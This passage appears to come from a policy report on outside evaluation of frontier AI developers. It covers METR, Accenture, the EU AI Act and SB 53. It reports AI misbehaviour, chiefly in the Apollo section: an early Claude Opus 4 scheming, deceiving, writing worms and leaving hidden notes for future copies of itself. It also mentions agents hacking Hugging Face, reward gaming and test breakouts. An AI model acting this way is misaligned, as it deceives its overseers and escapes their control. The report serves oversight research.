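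METR needs access from Anthropic to do its work, and it may soften its wording because Anthropic could end that access, even if Anthropic never threatens to. METR has disclosed this problem and has since negotiated better publication terms, but neither step removes the incentive. Refusing payment does not remove it either, because METR would still risk losing access.

The record since the pilot is fairly encouraging. METR pointed out that Anthropic had miscounted its staff survey, and wrote in November that the company had plausibly crossed its own warning threshold. The evidence for the second finding was ambiguous, so an evaluator mainly trying to please Anthropic could easily have justified leaving it out. But readers can only see what METR chose to publish, so these examples cannot show how much it held back.

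### About 35 people

Gyges cites METR's statement to the press that it has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. METR's website supports the figure, listing 25 technical and seven operations staff in addition to leadership and policy staff. Gyges doubts that more than a tiny fraction of METR's employees work directly on evaluations. The list suggests that METR has more technical people than this implies, though they also do research and engineering.

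METR could not easily repeat its Anthropic arrangement elsewhere. Teams of six at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would take up 24 people, almost its entire technical staff, and leave hardly anyone to design tests or investigate incidents. A team of six also cannot watch everything that thousands of employees and their AI agents do. Comparing headcounts exaggerates this problem, however, because an evaluator can learn a lot from a sample of records and interviews.

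More money will help only if METR can find suitable people to hire. A small team can also use AI agents to read far more than its members could alone, as the Hugging Face investigators did, but this makes the evaluator more dependent on developers' models and exposes it to the models' mistakes.

### How METR and Anthropic answer

METR has long accepted part of Gyges's conclusion. In 2024 it said in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* that it had not intended to claim to be "providing meaningful oversight or accountability". It also wrote that the 2026 pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability". Gyges therefore disagrees mainly with Amodei's comparison to bank supervisors, but also blames METR for not correcting it. Gyges accuses Amodei of deliberately trying to sabotage regulation, which goes well beyond the evidence in the essay, since a weak comparison can be made in good faith.

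In its October announcement, Anthropic listed what it thinks an evaluator needs. One requirement is expertise, including understanding how evaluations can go wrong, for instance when a model only pretends to have the values its developer wants. Another is independence, which means evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally.

METR meets the financial part of this standard fairly well, apart from the free tokens. The operational part is harder to meet, because a team that works in Anthropic's offices, on its laptops and with its internal tools depends on the company for almost everything it does there. Any embedded evaluator would have this problem unless someone other than the developer could guarantee its access.

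### Accenture's billion-dollar arrangement

Anthropic also has a paid evaluator. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced on 18 September that the consulting company Accenture would evaluate and red-team Anthropic's models, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Faculty, Accenture's AI business, leads the work. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity. If each spread the minimum evenly, it would spend $200 million a year, nearly three times what METR raised in its record six months.

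Money on this scale could solve the staffing problem. But Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will fund the work directly, though it said when announcing this that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic also acknowledged that there was no settled system for funding independent evaluation, and no standard for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report their findings.

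Accenture also does a great deal of business with Anthropic. In December 2025 Anthropic announced a joint business group with Accenture, built around Claude, and said that about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on Claude. According to Stanciuc, Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

With annual revenue of about $70 billion, Accenture could easily survive losing the evaluation contract. Its wider interest in Claude is more worrying, because an Accenture report that Claude was unsafe could put off clients to whom other Accenture staff were recommending it. US rules for financial audits prohibit most direct business relationships between an accounting firm and the company it audits. Accenture's position is hard to reconcile with the criteria that Anthropic published four weeks later, unless "financially dependent" means that the evaluator could not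 survive without Anthropic.

Accenture may still do good work, and its experience with how businesses use AI could help it find problems that METR would miss. But it has the conflict of interest that METR avoided by refusing payment, and a developer with several evaluators to choose from can give more work to the lenient ones.

### The auditor experiment in Gujarat

The best experimental evidence on who should choose and pay an auditor comes from pollution control in India. The state of Gujarat required certain industrial plants to submit yearly environmental audits, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to test an alternative. They studied 473 plants for two years and randomly placed about half of them under new rules:

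- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Technical teams measured the pollution again at a random sample of plants to check the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported many readings just below the legal limit. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors working under the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. Firms that worked under both systems at the same time also reported more truthfully under the new one, which suggests that the incentives, rather than a few dishonest firms, caused much of the false reporting.

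The plants under the new rules also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical spread in readings. Most of the reduction came from the heaviest polluters.

### What carries over to AI

The experiment is a strong reason to worry about arrangements like Accenture's, in which the company being assessed chooses and pays the evaluator. It is less informative about METR, which Anthropic chooses but does not pay. The researchers changed the choice of auditor, the source of the fee and the checks on accuracy together, so it is impossible to tell from their main comparison how much each contributed. Refusing payment, as METR does, might bring only part of the benefit.

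The effect sizes from Gujarat do not apply to METR. Many auditors in Gujarat reported false numbers, and there is no evidence that METR has done anything similar. The bias METR has admitted affects which weak claims it leaves out and how hard it resists redactions.

AI evaluations are also much harder to check than chimney measurements, which a second team can repeat and compare. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, considers repeatable tests and evaluators' expertise important alongside access. A second evaluator could rerun a benchmark if it had the same model. But METR's most important conclusions rest on judgment about ambiguous evidence, and two honest teams could disagree. Paying evaluators for accuracy would be harder still, because nobody knows the true risk of losing control of a model.

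Random assignment requires auditors who can do one another's jobs, but most AI evaluators specialise. A lottery might send a virology group to study an AI agent's attempts to escape monitoring. Proposals to assign evaluators or fund them centrally would have to deal with this shortage of interchangeable evaluators.

The fall in pollution may be the hardest result to reproduce. Gujarat's regulator could penalise plants and even close them, so heavy polluters had reason to fear a truthful report. AI developers face no such threat from METR's reports, so more truthful reports would reduce the danger from AI only if developers acted on them for other reasons.

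## Whether findings change what developers do

AI developers are free to disregard findings from METR and other private evaluators. Those that respond can correct a risk assessment or the tests behind it, change safeguards such as how they monitor or train a model, or delay, restrict or cancel a release. In other cases, outsiders see no change.

A developer that makes a change after an outside finding may have had another reason for it. The evidence that the finding caused the change is strong if the developer has said publicly what it changed and why, and weak if only the timing fits.

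| Outside finding | What happened afterwards | Evidence of a causal link |
|---|---|---|
| METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, 2025 and 2026 | Document: Anthropic revised its drafts | Strong, because METR listed objections that the revisions resolved |
| METR's review of the gpt-oss tests, 2025 | Document: OpenAI improved its experiments and its paper | Strong, because OpenAI said which recommendations it had adopted |
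| Apollo's warning about an early Claude Opus 4, 2025 | Safeguard: Anthropic worked on the problem before release | Weak, because Anthropic said it had already seen similar behaviour |
| The UK institute's report on Claude Mythos 5, August 2026 | Safeguard: Anthropic paused some tests and training and added monitoring | Moderate, because Anthropic also cited incidents it had found itself |
| METR's study of acceleration at Anthropic, November 2026 | Release: Anthropic delayed training its next model | Weak, because only the timing fits |
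| METR's request that OpenAI state clear danger thresholds, 2025 | No visible change: OpenAI kept them private | None needed |

The best evidence that findings affect developers comes from changes to their documents, partly because a reviewer can compare two drafts. Outsiders rarely have similar evidence of whether findings affected a release decision.

### Seventeen recommendations on gpt-oss

Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, it experimented with training the model to be harmful, including training it to stop refusing harmful requests. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) describes these experiments. METR (2025) reviewed the methods using an early draft of that paper, a description of the training data, and transcripts from o4-mini, an earlier model on which OpenAI had tried the same approach.

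METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as highly urgent. Two of the six concerned ProtocolQA, a biology test. OpenAI's o3 was close to the company's "High" danger threshold and had beaten human experts on three of four biology tests, but not on ProtocolQA. A model's ProtocolQA score could therefore decide whether OpenAI rated it "High".

METR asked OpenAI to check that the test was robust and to train gpt-oss on more material like it. OpenAI reran all the models on a corrected version because the earlier one had overstated their performance. It also added training data consisting of biology protocols into which o3 had inserted errors. In response to three other urgent recommendations, OpenAI showed how one test score changed with more computing power, defined the attacker's resources, and published results for a version trained only not to refuse. Those results help readers tell whether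 a low score reflects a refusal or a lack of ability.

| Type of recommendation | Made | Implemented, by METR's count | Urgent ones implemented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bringing out the model's abilities | 7 | 5 | 4 of 4 |
| Additional tests | 6 | 2 | 1 of 1 |
| Safeguards | 1 | 0 | None made |
| Other information | 3 | 1 | 0 of 1 |
| Total | 17 | 8 | 5 of 6 |

OpenAI counted nine of the 17 recommendations as adopted and declined the other eight. METR counted eight as implemented. These were five of the six urgent recommendations and three of the other eleven, which suggests that OpenAI followed METR's priorities. The ninth in OpenAI's count may be the remaining urgent recommendation, which METR classed as only partly addressed.

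The sixth urgent recommendation was to state clear criteria for rating a model "High". OpenAI replied that it decides through "a holistic process". When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds in advance for biological and chemical risks, but it did not share the thresholds, its reasons for them or how it had registered them. Outsiders therefore cannot tell what test result would have led OpenAI to withhold the weights.

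OpenAI had also limited what the reviewers could recommend. Suggestions had to concern catastrophic risk, improve the tests or add new ones, and take no more than 14 business days to implement. METR did not assess whether publishing the weights was a good idea. The review's scope also excluded scenarios such as a biology start-up heavily retraining the model and publishing the result, which others could then misuse.

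OpenAI says its internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the final tests before the release and concluded that even the maliciously trained model did not reach "High". METR's review could have changed the release only indirectly, if the improved tests had produced a more alarming score. Its effect on the tests is about as well documented as any such effect in the field, but other outside reviewers also took part, and some may have asked for the same changes.

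### Apollo's advice against releasing Claude Opus 4

Apollo Research's warning about Claude Opus 4 sounds much more like a case where an evaluator stopped a release. Apollo tested an early version for sabotage and found that the model schemed and deceived more than any other frontier model it had encountered, according to Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025). The model tried to write self-propagating worms, fabricated legal documents and left hidden notes for future copies of itself. Apollo Research's *More capable models are better at in-context scheming* adds that these attempts would probably not have worked in practice.

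Apollo advised Anthropic against deploying this early version "either internally or externally" because it schemed so often, though Apollo thought it was not capable enough for its scheming to cause a catastrophe. *Notes on Claude 4 System Card* quotes this advice from the system card. Anthropic replied in the card that Apollo's findings largely matched what its own staff had seen. It attributed them mostly to the version's willingness to follow harmful system prompts (the standing instructions that tell a model how to behave), a problem Anthropic had not yet dealt with when it gave Apollo the model.

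Anthropic released a later version in May 2025. Developers test early versions partly to find faults they can fix before launch, so this should not be counted as a blocked release. Anthropic had already noticed the system-prompt problem and would probably have worked on it without Apollo. Apollo's clearest contribution was to put an outsider's plain advice not to deploy on the public record, with Anthropic's permission.

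It is harder to say whether the fix was good enough. According to a comment under *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Anthropic did not hire Apollo again to test the final model. The commenter called this a strange choice, but thought other companies were far worse. Apollo therefore could not confirm before the launch that the scheming was gone, including the part that Anthropic's explanation did not cover. A second test might also have found subtler problems that are easy to miss when a model fails in obvious ways. Apollo also could not check whether Anthropic's staff had followed its advice about internal use of the early version.

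### The training pauses of summer 2026

There is no well-documented case of an outside evaluator's finding delaying or stopping the public release of a model. Developers did pause some training and testing after the hacking incidents of July 2026, and evaluators were involved in some of those incidents.

In August, Anthropic announced that it had paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models and, briefly, its own. It also paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Meanwhile, it built a classifier that detects when a model tries to break out of a test, blocks the action and alerts a human. It then asked every outside tester using models with reduced cyber safeguards to cut off internet access by default, state in each prompt what the model may attack, and check that each task can be solved. By 31 August most of the training had resumed, but some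 high-risk environments still awaited human review.

Anthropic's pause is probably the closest that outside evidence has come to changing how a company develops its models. Mills and Sabin (2026) note in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* that Anthropic had previously said it would not need to pause if it followed its safety guardrails. But the UK institute's report was only one of the reasons for the pause, and the three incidents that Anthropic had disclosed itself might have been enough. The institute's finding also came from an accident in its own test, which was not meant to assess whether Anthropic should pause.

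The evidence that outside evaluators influenced decisions is weaker for OpenAI. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models meant for release, and said the company's largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI gave two main reasons: the attack on Hugging Face, and its own preliminary evidence that its coming model Astra might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) had already reported on 30 July that Sam Altman said the attack forced a pause in training. OpenAI had agreed to let in the investigators from METR and Redwood only one day earlier, so their findings cannot have caused that pause.

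Developers have also interrupted training because of internal evidence that no outsider had seen. In February 2026 Anthropic discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview because the model was learning to game its rewards. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them.

### Anthropic's delay in November

On 30 November Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic would move the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The delay would last at least six weeks, and longer if the company was not satisfied with its progress on safety. Amodei called six weeks substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

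News reports differ on what Anthropic paused. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Ortutay's more specific account gives dates for the training delay. Starting training later would normally delay the release too, but it does not by itself mean that Anthropic is withholding a finished model.

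The announcement came 25 days after METR published its study of acceleration at Anthropic. Ortutay mentions METR's estimate but does not present it as the cause. Amodei said that no specific incident or concern had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". A British MP asked the government about the pause. The answer, in UK Parliament's *USA* (2026), mentioned that the UK institute tests models before deployment but did not connect any test with Anthropic's decision. This omission means little, because the question was about talks with the United States.

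METR's work could still have had some influence. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Amodei also proposed that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to help build the next one, and that Anthropic will try a 14-day version. Such a rule would address the feedback loop that METR had studied. However, Amodei had already argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer. He wrote that in September, before METR had finished its study. The study also relied on Anthropic's own data, so the company's leaders probably learned less from it than the public did.

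Anthropic was also under other pressure. Several safety researchers had broken with the company, more than 100 people had protested outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading, and a coalition had declared that the company was not a safe AI lab. Nobody outside Anthropic can separate the effect of METR's report from the effect of these other pressures.

### Developers that outsiders hardly test

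Every example so far involves Anthropic or OpenAI, as do all twelve evaluation reports that METR lists as partnerships with developers. METR says that xAI has given it access and free tokens, but the list has no report on an xAI model.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) provides a wider comparison. The institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published grades for nine developers in July 2026:

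| Developer | Overall grade | Risk assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ |
| Meta | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F |
| xAI | F | D- |
| DeepSeek | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F |

The Future of Life Institute ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because OpenAI worked with various outside testers. The grade combines six indicators, so a company with an F may still have had outside testing, but an F suggests that the public has little evidence of serious testing by anyone.

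Some companies in the bottom half of the table publish their models' weights. Outsiders can test those models after release, as METR did with DeepSeek's and Alibaba's, but by then a worrying result cannot change the release.

### Why silence is hard to read

If a developer reports no outside findings, it may have ignored a finding or fixed the problem privately. The evaluator may also have found nothing, either because the model was fine or because the evaluator had too little time or access to discover the fault. These possibilities call for very different reactions, but readers can't distinguish them from one vague sentence about outside testing in a system card. Brundage and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that the quality of reporting on outside assessments has declined over time.

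A comparison of drafts is often the best evidence of what a reviewer changed, but confidentiality can keep it out of the published review. In its gpt-oss review, METR originally compared OpenAI's published paper with an earlier draft when it discussed the company's response to the recommendation on danger thresholds. OpenAI asked METR to remove the comparison because it treats unpublished drafts as confidential. METR agreed, and said the edit did not alter its conclusions.

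Unreported tests create a similar problem. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which proposes a standard format for reporting AI tests, calls this the "file-drawer" risk. If evaluators test five versions of a model and the developer reports only the best result, readers will think the model is safer than the evidence suggests. A report in this format would state whether anyone tested earlier versions without reporting the results, who received the results at each stage, and what legal or strategic constraints limited publication.

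METR's list of recommendations for gpt-oss is a better example to follow than most system cards, because readers can see what OpenAI did with each type of request. Such a table takes little work to produce and rarely needs to reveal technical secrets, but it requires the developer's consent. A company that rejected most of an evaluator's urgent advice would have an obvious reason to refuse.

### Pressure from staff, customers, investors and the press

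Some people think outside findings can change a company's behaviour even if no law requires it to act on them. Amodei makes a version of this argument, which he calls "Race to the Top", in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). When a recruit joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few recruits have done so, he says, other companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Customers and the media can have a similar effect. If this is right, an evaluator needs only to make good and bad practice visible, and companies will compete to look better.

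In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) likes the recruiting story but points out that candidates may praise a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. His larger objection is that a leading company draws its competitors into a faster race on capabilities as well as one on safety, and he considers even Anthropic's safety practices badly inadequate. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that a few unregulated companies racing for customers and investment will produce the worst outcomes, and notes that Anthropic is winning that race.

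Employees have the best claim to have changed what developers do. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed within hours. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that some people in the industry saw the training pauses as a direct result of the letter. But OpenAI and Anthropic had also just discovered that their agents could attack real organisations, which explains the pauses at least as well. The letter also asked the US government to help build a mechanism for slowing AI development, which suggests that the signatories did not think pressure from employees was enough.

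Customers can put pressure on a company only if they can compare it with others, and some groups now publish such comparisons. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a test of how much an attacker would have to spend to get past each model's safeguards reliably. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the test, but the safeguards on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be broken for under $300. In Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons has a 5.7% chance of success with Google's Gemini 4 Neon and a 1.4% chance with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

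These rankings make it easier to embarrass the weaker companies. FAR.AI's also comes with a minimum standard that consists entirely of defences some developers already use, so a company that falls short cannot easily say the standard is impossible to meet. But neither ranking is evidence that customers have switched models because of poor safeguards, or that Google or xAI has improved its models in response. The two sets of figures also come from different tests, so they cannot measure Google's progress between July and November.

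Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced its delay, which is weak evidence that investors will tolerate a modest pause. One day's trading can have many causes, and rumours that Anthropic's AI had made a breakthrough against encryption had spread over the weekend. Investors were also reacting to the company's own announcement rather than to an evaluator's warning. Two weeks after METR reported that the pace of the company's progress had roughly doubled, Anthropic completed the largest initial public offering on record. A finding that worries safety researchers may please shareholders, because faster progress can also mean better products.

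Informal pressure has not prevented companies from lowering their standards, either. *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, 2026) reports that the Future of Life Institute found the largest developers had weakened key safety commitments as their models became more powerful. The companies with the lowest grades also have the least to lose, since few of their customers or recruits chose them for their safety record.

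Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit that works on AI standards, welcomed the summer pauses but told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", rather than "ad hoc decisions to slow down". In the same essay, Amodei also calls for laws to supplement the Race to the Top. These would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would block the training or deployment of very capable models without better safeguards.

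## Government testing bodies and what laws and pledges require

A law can impose duties on developers, such as having their models tested, or give evaluators powers, such as demanding access to those models. If a law only imposes duties, the developer usually picks the evaluator and negotiates the terms, so the evaluator still needs the developer's consent.

Most of the rules in force in December 2026 place duties on developers. The European Commission can demand access to a model for itself and for experts it appoints, but private evaluators such as METR cannot. The British and American government testing bodies also cannot compel access, and they cannot block a release.

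### Britain's AI Security Institute

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, set up the UK AI Security Institute in November 2023. Its stated aim is to give governments "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI" (Jones, 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*). The institute is part of the government but is not a regulator, and no Act of Parliament lets it demand a model, fine a developer or stop a release.

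Out-Law News' *AI safety risk testing regime agreed at safety summit* describes a 2023 agreement with companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Under it, government agencies in ten countries and the EU would test next-generation models before and after deployment. The agreement was voluntary, so the agencies' access depended on companies keeping their promises, and a company that later withheld a model from testing would not be breaking the law.

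After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, Chi Onwurah, the MP who chairs the House of Commons science committee, questioned whether such promises were enough. In a letter of 4 September, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Onwurah asked the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, whether the government was considering statutory requirements and what rules there were on reporting incidents like the hack. Within days, newspapers reported that the institute had not received one of the most powerful models on the market.

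### The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation

CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an agency of the Department of Commerce. In August 2024 it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after their release. The Trump administration renamed it in June 2025 and assigned it to lead unclassified evaluations of national security risks, under voluntary agreements with developers. Google, Microsoft and xAI have since agreed to pre-release reviews.

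In June 2026 President Trump signed an order that expanded government testing without making it compulsory. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reports that developers can give national security agencies early access to their most cyber-capable models for up to 30 days. The order gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch. Fortune (2026) reports that Trump had cancelled a signing event in May because he disliked an earlier version and did not want to "get in the way of" America's lead over China.

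The US government has not told the public how it judges AI models. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported in August that only a select group of companies would know the details. The government has good reason to hide particular test questions, since developers could train models on them. But without the framework, outsiders cannot tell what the government looks for or what result would worry it, so they learn very little from a statement that a model has been through American review.

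The US government can restrict a model through export law, but CAISI does not hold that power. In June 2026 the administration temporarily restricted exports of Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which in effect banned foreigners from using them, after the Department of Commerce raised concerns that users could get around the models' safeguards (Kelly, 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). A test result could presumably prompt such a restriction. But export controls are a poor substitute for a power to stop an unsafe release, because they are mainly designed to keep technology from foreigners and do little about a model that could escape its developer's control at home.

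### The model that Britain did not get to test

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without first submitting it to the UK institute, the first time the company had bypassed the institute before releasing a model. Kelly cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic had given similar American organisations access. METR, a private organisation, had also tested the model.

In its launch announcement, Anthropic wrote that the model was "only available to a set of US organisations" and that it was working with the US government to expand access to more domestic and international partners as quickly as possible. This explains why a British bank, for example, could not use Mythos 5.1. Anthropic did not explain in the announcement why it could not make an exception for a government institute that had tested earlier models, or say whether the US government had asked it not to.

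Politico gave a fuller explanation on 24 September, reporting that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until US officials had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official said the administration wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. The official called this "our policy with every new frontier model" and said one reason was that the developers were American companies.

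Anthropic appears to have complied with the request, though it declined to comment. The institute did test OpenAI's Astra model in early September, according to Jones, so either American officials had finished with Astra by then or OpenAI did not follow the policy. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) counts the September reports as a second refusal by Anthropic within a month, but Stan names only Mythos 5.1, so there may have been just one.

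*Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) describes fears in Britain that the decision would lead to only the US government reviewing frontier AI. If that happened, the public would lose a body that publishes many of its results and would have to rely on one whose framework is secret.

On 12 October Narayan announced that the institute would keep its pre-release access to models, after Britain worked closely with the United States on the matter. He told Bloomberg he was "very confident" that it could test the latest models. But *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) also quotes him as saying that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". On 3 December, in the answer recorded by UK Parliament, the government said the institute still had strong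 relationships with developers, including Anthropic.

Britain recovered its access through diplomacy. It had no legal claim to the model, so it could not have sued Anthropic if the talks had failed. The episode also shows that an evaluator can lose access because another government pressures the developer, even if the developer has no complaint about the evaluator. A British law requiring tests before a model is sold in Britain would have strengthened the institute's position, but Anthropic could have chosen not to sell the model there. Such a law might have made no difference for Mythos 5.1, because no British customer could use it yet.

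### The EU AI Act

The EU has the strongest powers of any government discussed here. Its AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations falls into this category. Article 55 requires these providers to evaluate their models "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". They must also attack the models as an adversary would and document the results.

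Article 55 does not say who must do the testing. The Act's preamble mentions "internal or independent external testing", so a provider can use its own staff to meet its duty to evaluate its model and does not have to let an outsider evaluate it.

Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate a model itself. It can do this to check whether the provider is complying, if the information it has obtained from the provider is not enough, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. The Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate the model on its behalf. It can also request access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code.

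A provider that refuses this access or breaches its duties under Article 55 risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with an annual turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million.

If an evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, the Commission can require the provider to reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability on the EU market, or withdraw or recall the model. No finding by a private evaluator or the British institute leads to comparable measures.

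An expert the Commission appoints gets access through the Commission's authority, and only for that evaluation. METR's contract to advise the AI Office on loss-of-control risks does not by itself entitle METR to see any developer's model. But if the Commission appointed METR under Article 92, a developer could not refuse it access without risking a fine. METR's position would then be much closer to a bank examiner's than it is under its arrangement at Anthropic.

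The duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them with fines until 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules on "high-risk" AI systems, a separate category that includes software for hiring and credit scoring. The proposal did not change the August 2026 date for general-purpose models. By December 2026 the Commission had held its full powers for only four months.

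The Act is also weaker on the risks that METR's company-level assessments cover. Its duties concern models that a provider places on the EU market, and it is doubtful how far they apply to a model that a company in California uses only for its own research. Yet METR's study at Anthropic relied heavily on evidence about unreleased models.

### The Code of Practice and its exceptions

The EU Code of Practice comes closer to requiring outside evaluation. Signing is voluntary, but providers that sign can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the commitments on outside evaluators, and Meta refused to sign. A company that does not sign must still comply with the Act and show the Commission that its own methods are adequate.

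Signatories commit to having "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test a model for each systemic risk, in addition to their own tests. The evaluators need expertise in the risk, experience of testing models and good information security. There are two exceptions:

- **A similarly safe model.** The developer can skip outside evaluation for a given risk if the model is at least as safe, for that risk, as one that has already been through the full process. Among other conditions, the new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks.
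- **No suitable evaluator.** The developer can also proceed if it searched early and could not appoint anyone qualified. The Code gives a public call lasting 20 business days as an example of such a search.

In either case, the developer must take the added uncertainty into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The exception for similarly safe models is reasonable for minor updates, which would otherwise use up evaluators' limited time. But the developer decides whether the exception applies, partly by using benchmarks. If those benchmarks are saturated, as Anthropic's autonomy tests were for Opus 4.6, two models can get nearly the same score even if one is considerably more capable. The other exception could matter a great deal because there are few qualified evaluators, and a developer might truthfully report that all the suitable ones were busy.

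The Code also gives some protection to researchers who test a model after its release. Signatories commit to giving an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, including its chain of thought, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. They must not retaliate against evaluators who publish their findings, as long as the evaluators follow certain rules, such as not misusing private data. A signatory's disclosure policy cannot normally delay publication by more than 30 business days.

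This limit on delay is better for evaluators than many of METR's contracts have been. OpenAI, for instance, had a legal right to block parts of METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol. The limit is still a commitment by the developer, which publishes the selection criteria and picks the evaluators, so an organisation that the developer turns down gains nothing from the Code.

The Code's main contribution to evaluations before release is that signatories must report on them to the AI Office. A signatory must give the office any available reports from its outside evaluators, subject to existing confidentiality duties. If it used no outside evaluator, it must explain which exception applied. The Commission can then ask questions that readers of a system card cannot, such as why a developer chose one evaluator over another.

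A developer and the Commission could also disagree about what counts as "appropriate" access, and the evaluator has no formal role in resolving such a dispute.

### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. When such a developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". It must also publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how it uses third parties to assess these risks and its safeguards.

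A developer could comply with the law by truthfully stating that it had used no outside evaluator. The law also does not require a developer to name any evaluators it used, or to disclose how long they had, what they saw or what they concluded. A summer 2025 version of the bill would have required yearly independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill.

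The law's strongest provision for outside evaluation works indirectly, by requiring a large developer to comply with its own framework. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. If the framework says an outside evaluator will test every new model, that promise is enforceable for as long as it stays there, which gives cautious lawyers a reason to promise as little as possible. The developer can later weaken the framework, but it must publish any material change and its reasons within 30 days.

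The maximum penalty amounts to 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company covered, and a much smaller share for OpenAI or Anthropic. The embarrassment of being sued by the state would probably hurt these companies more than the fine.

In February 2026 The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the transparency act by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI disagreed with the group's reading of the framework. Only the attorney general can seek penalties under the act, so watchdog groups can complain but cannot enforce it. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the private plaintiffs suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack rely mainly on California's computer fraud law, but also cite the transparency act to argue that the agents' autonomy is no defence.

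SB 53 covers some of the risks from internally used models that the EU Act may miss. Large developers must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, but they can make those assessments without involving outsiders. The law also protects certain employees who report dangers, but not outside evaluators, who remain bound by any confidentiality terms they signed.

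### New York's RAISE Act

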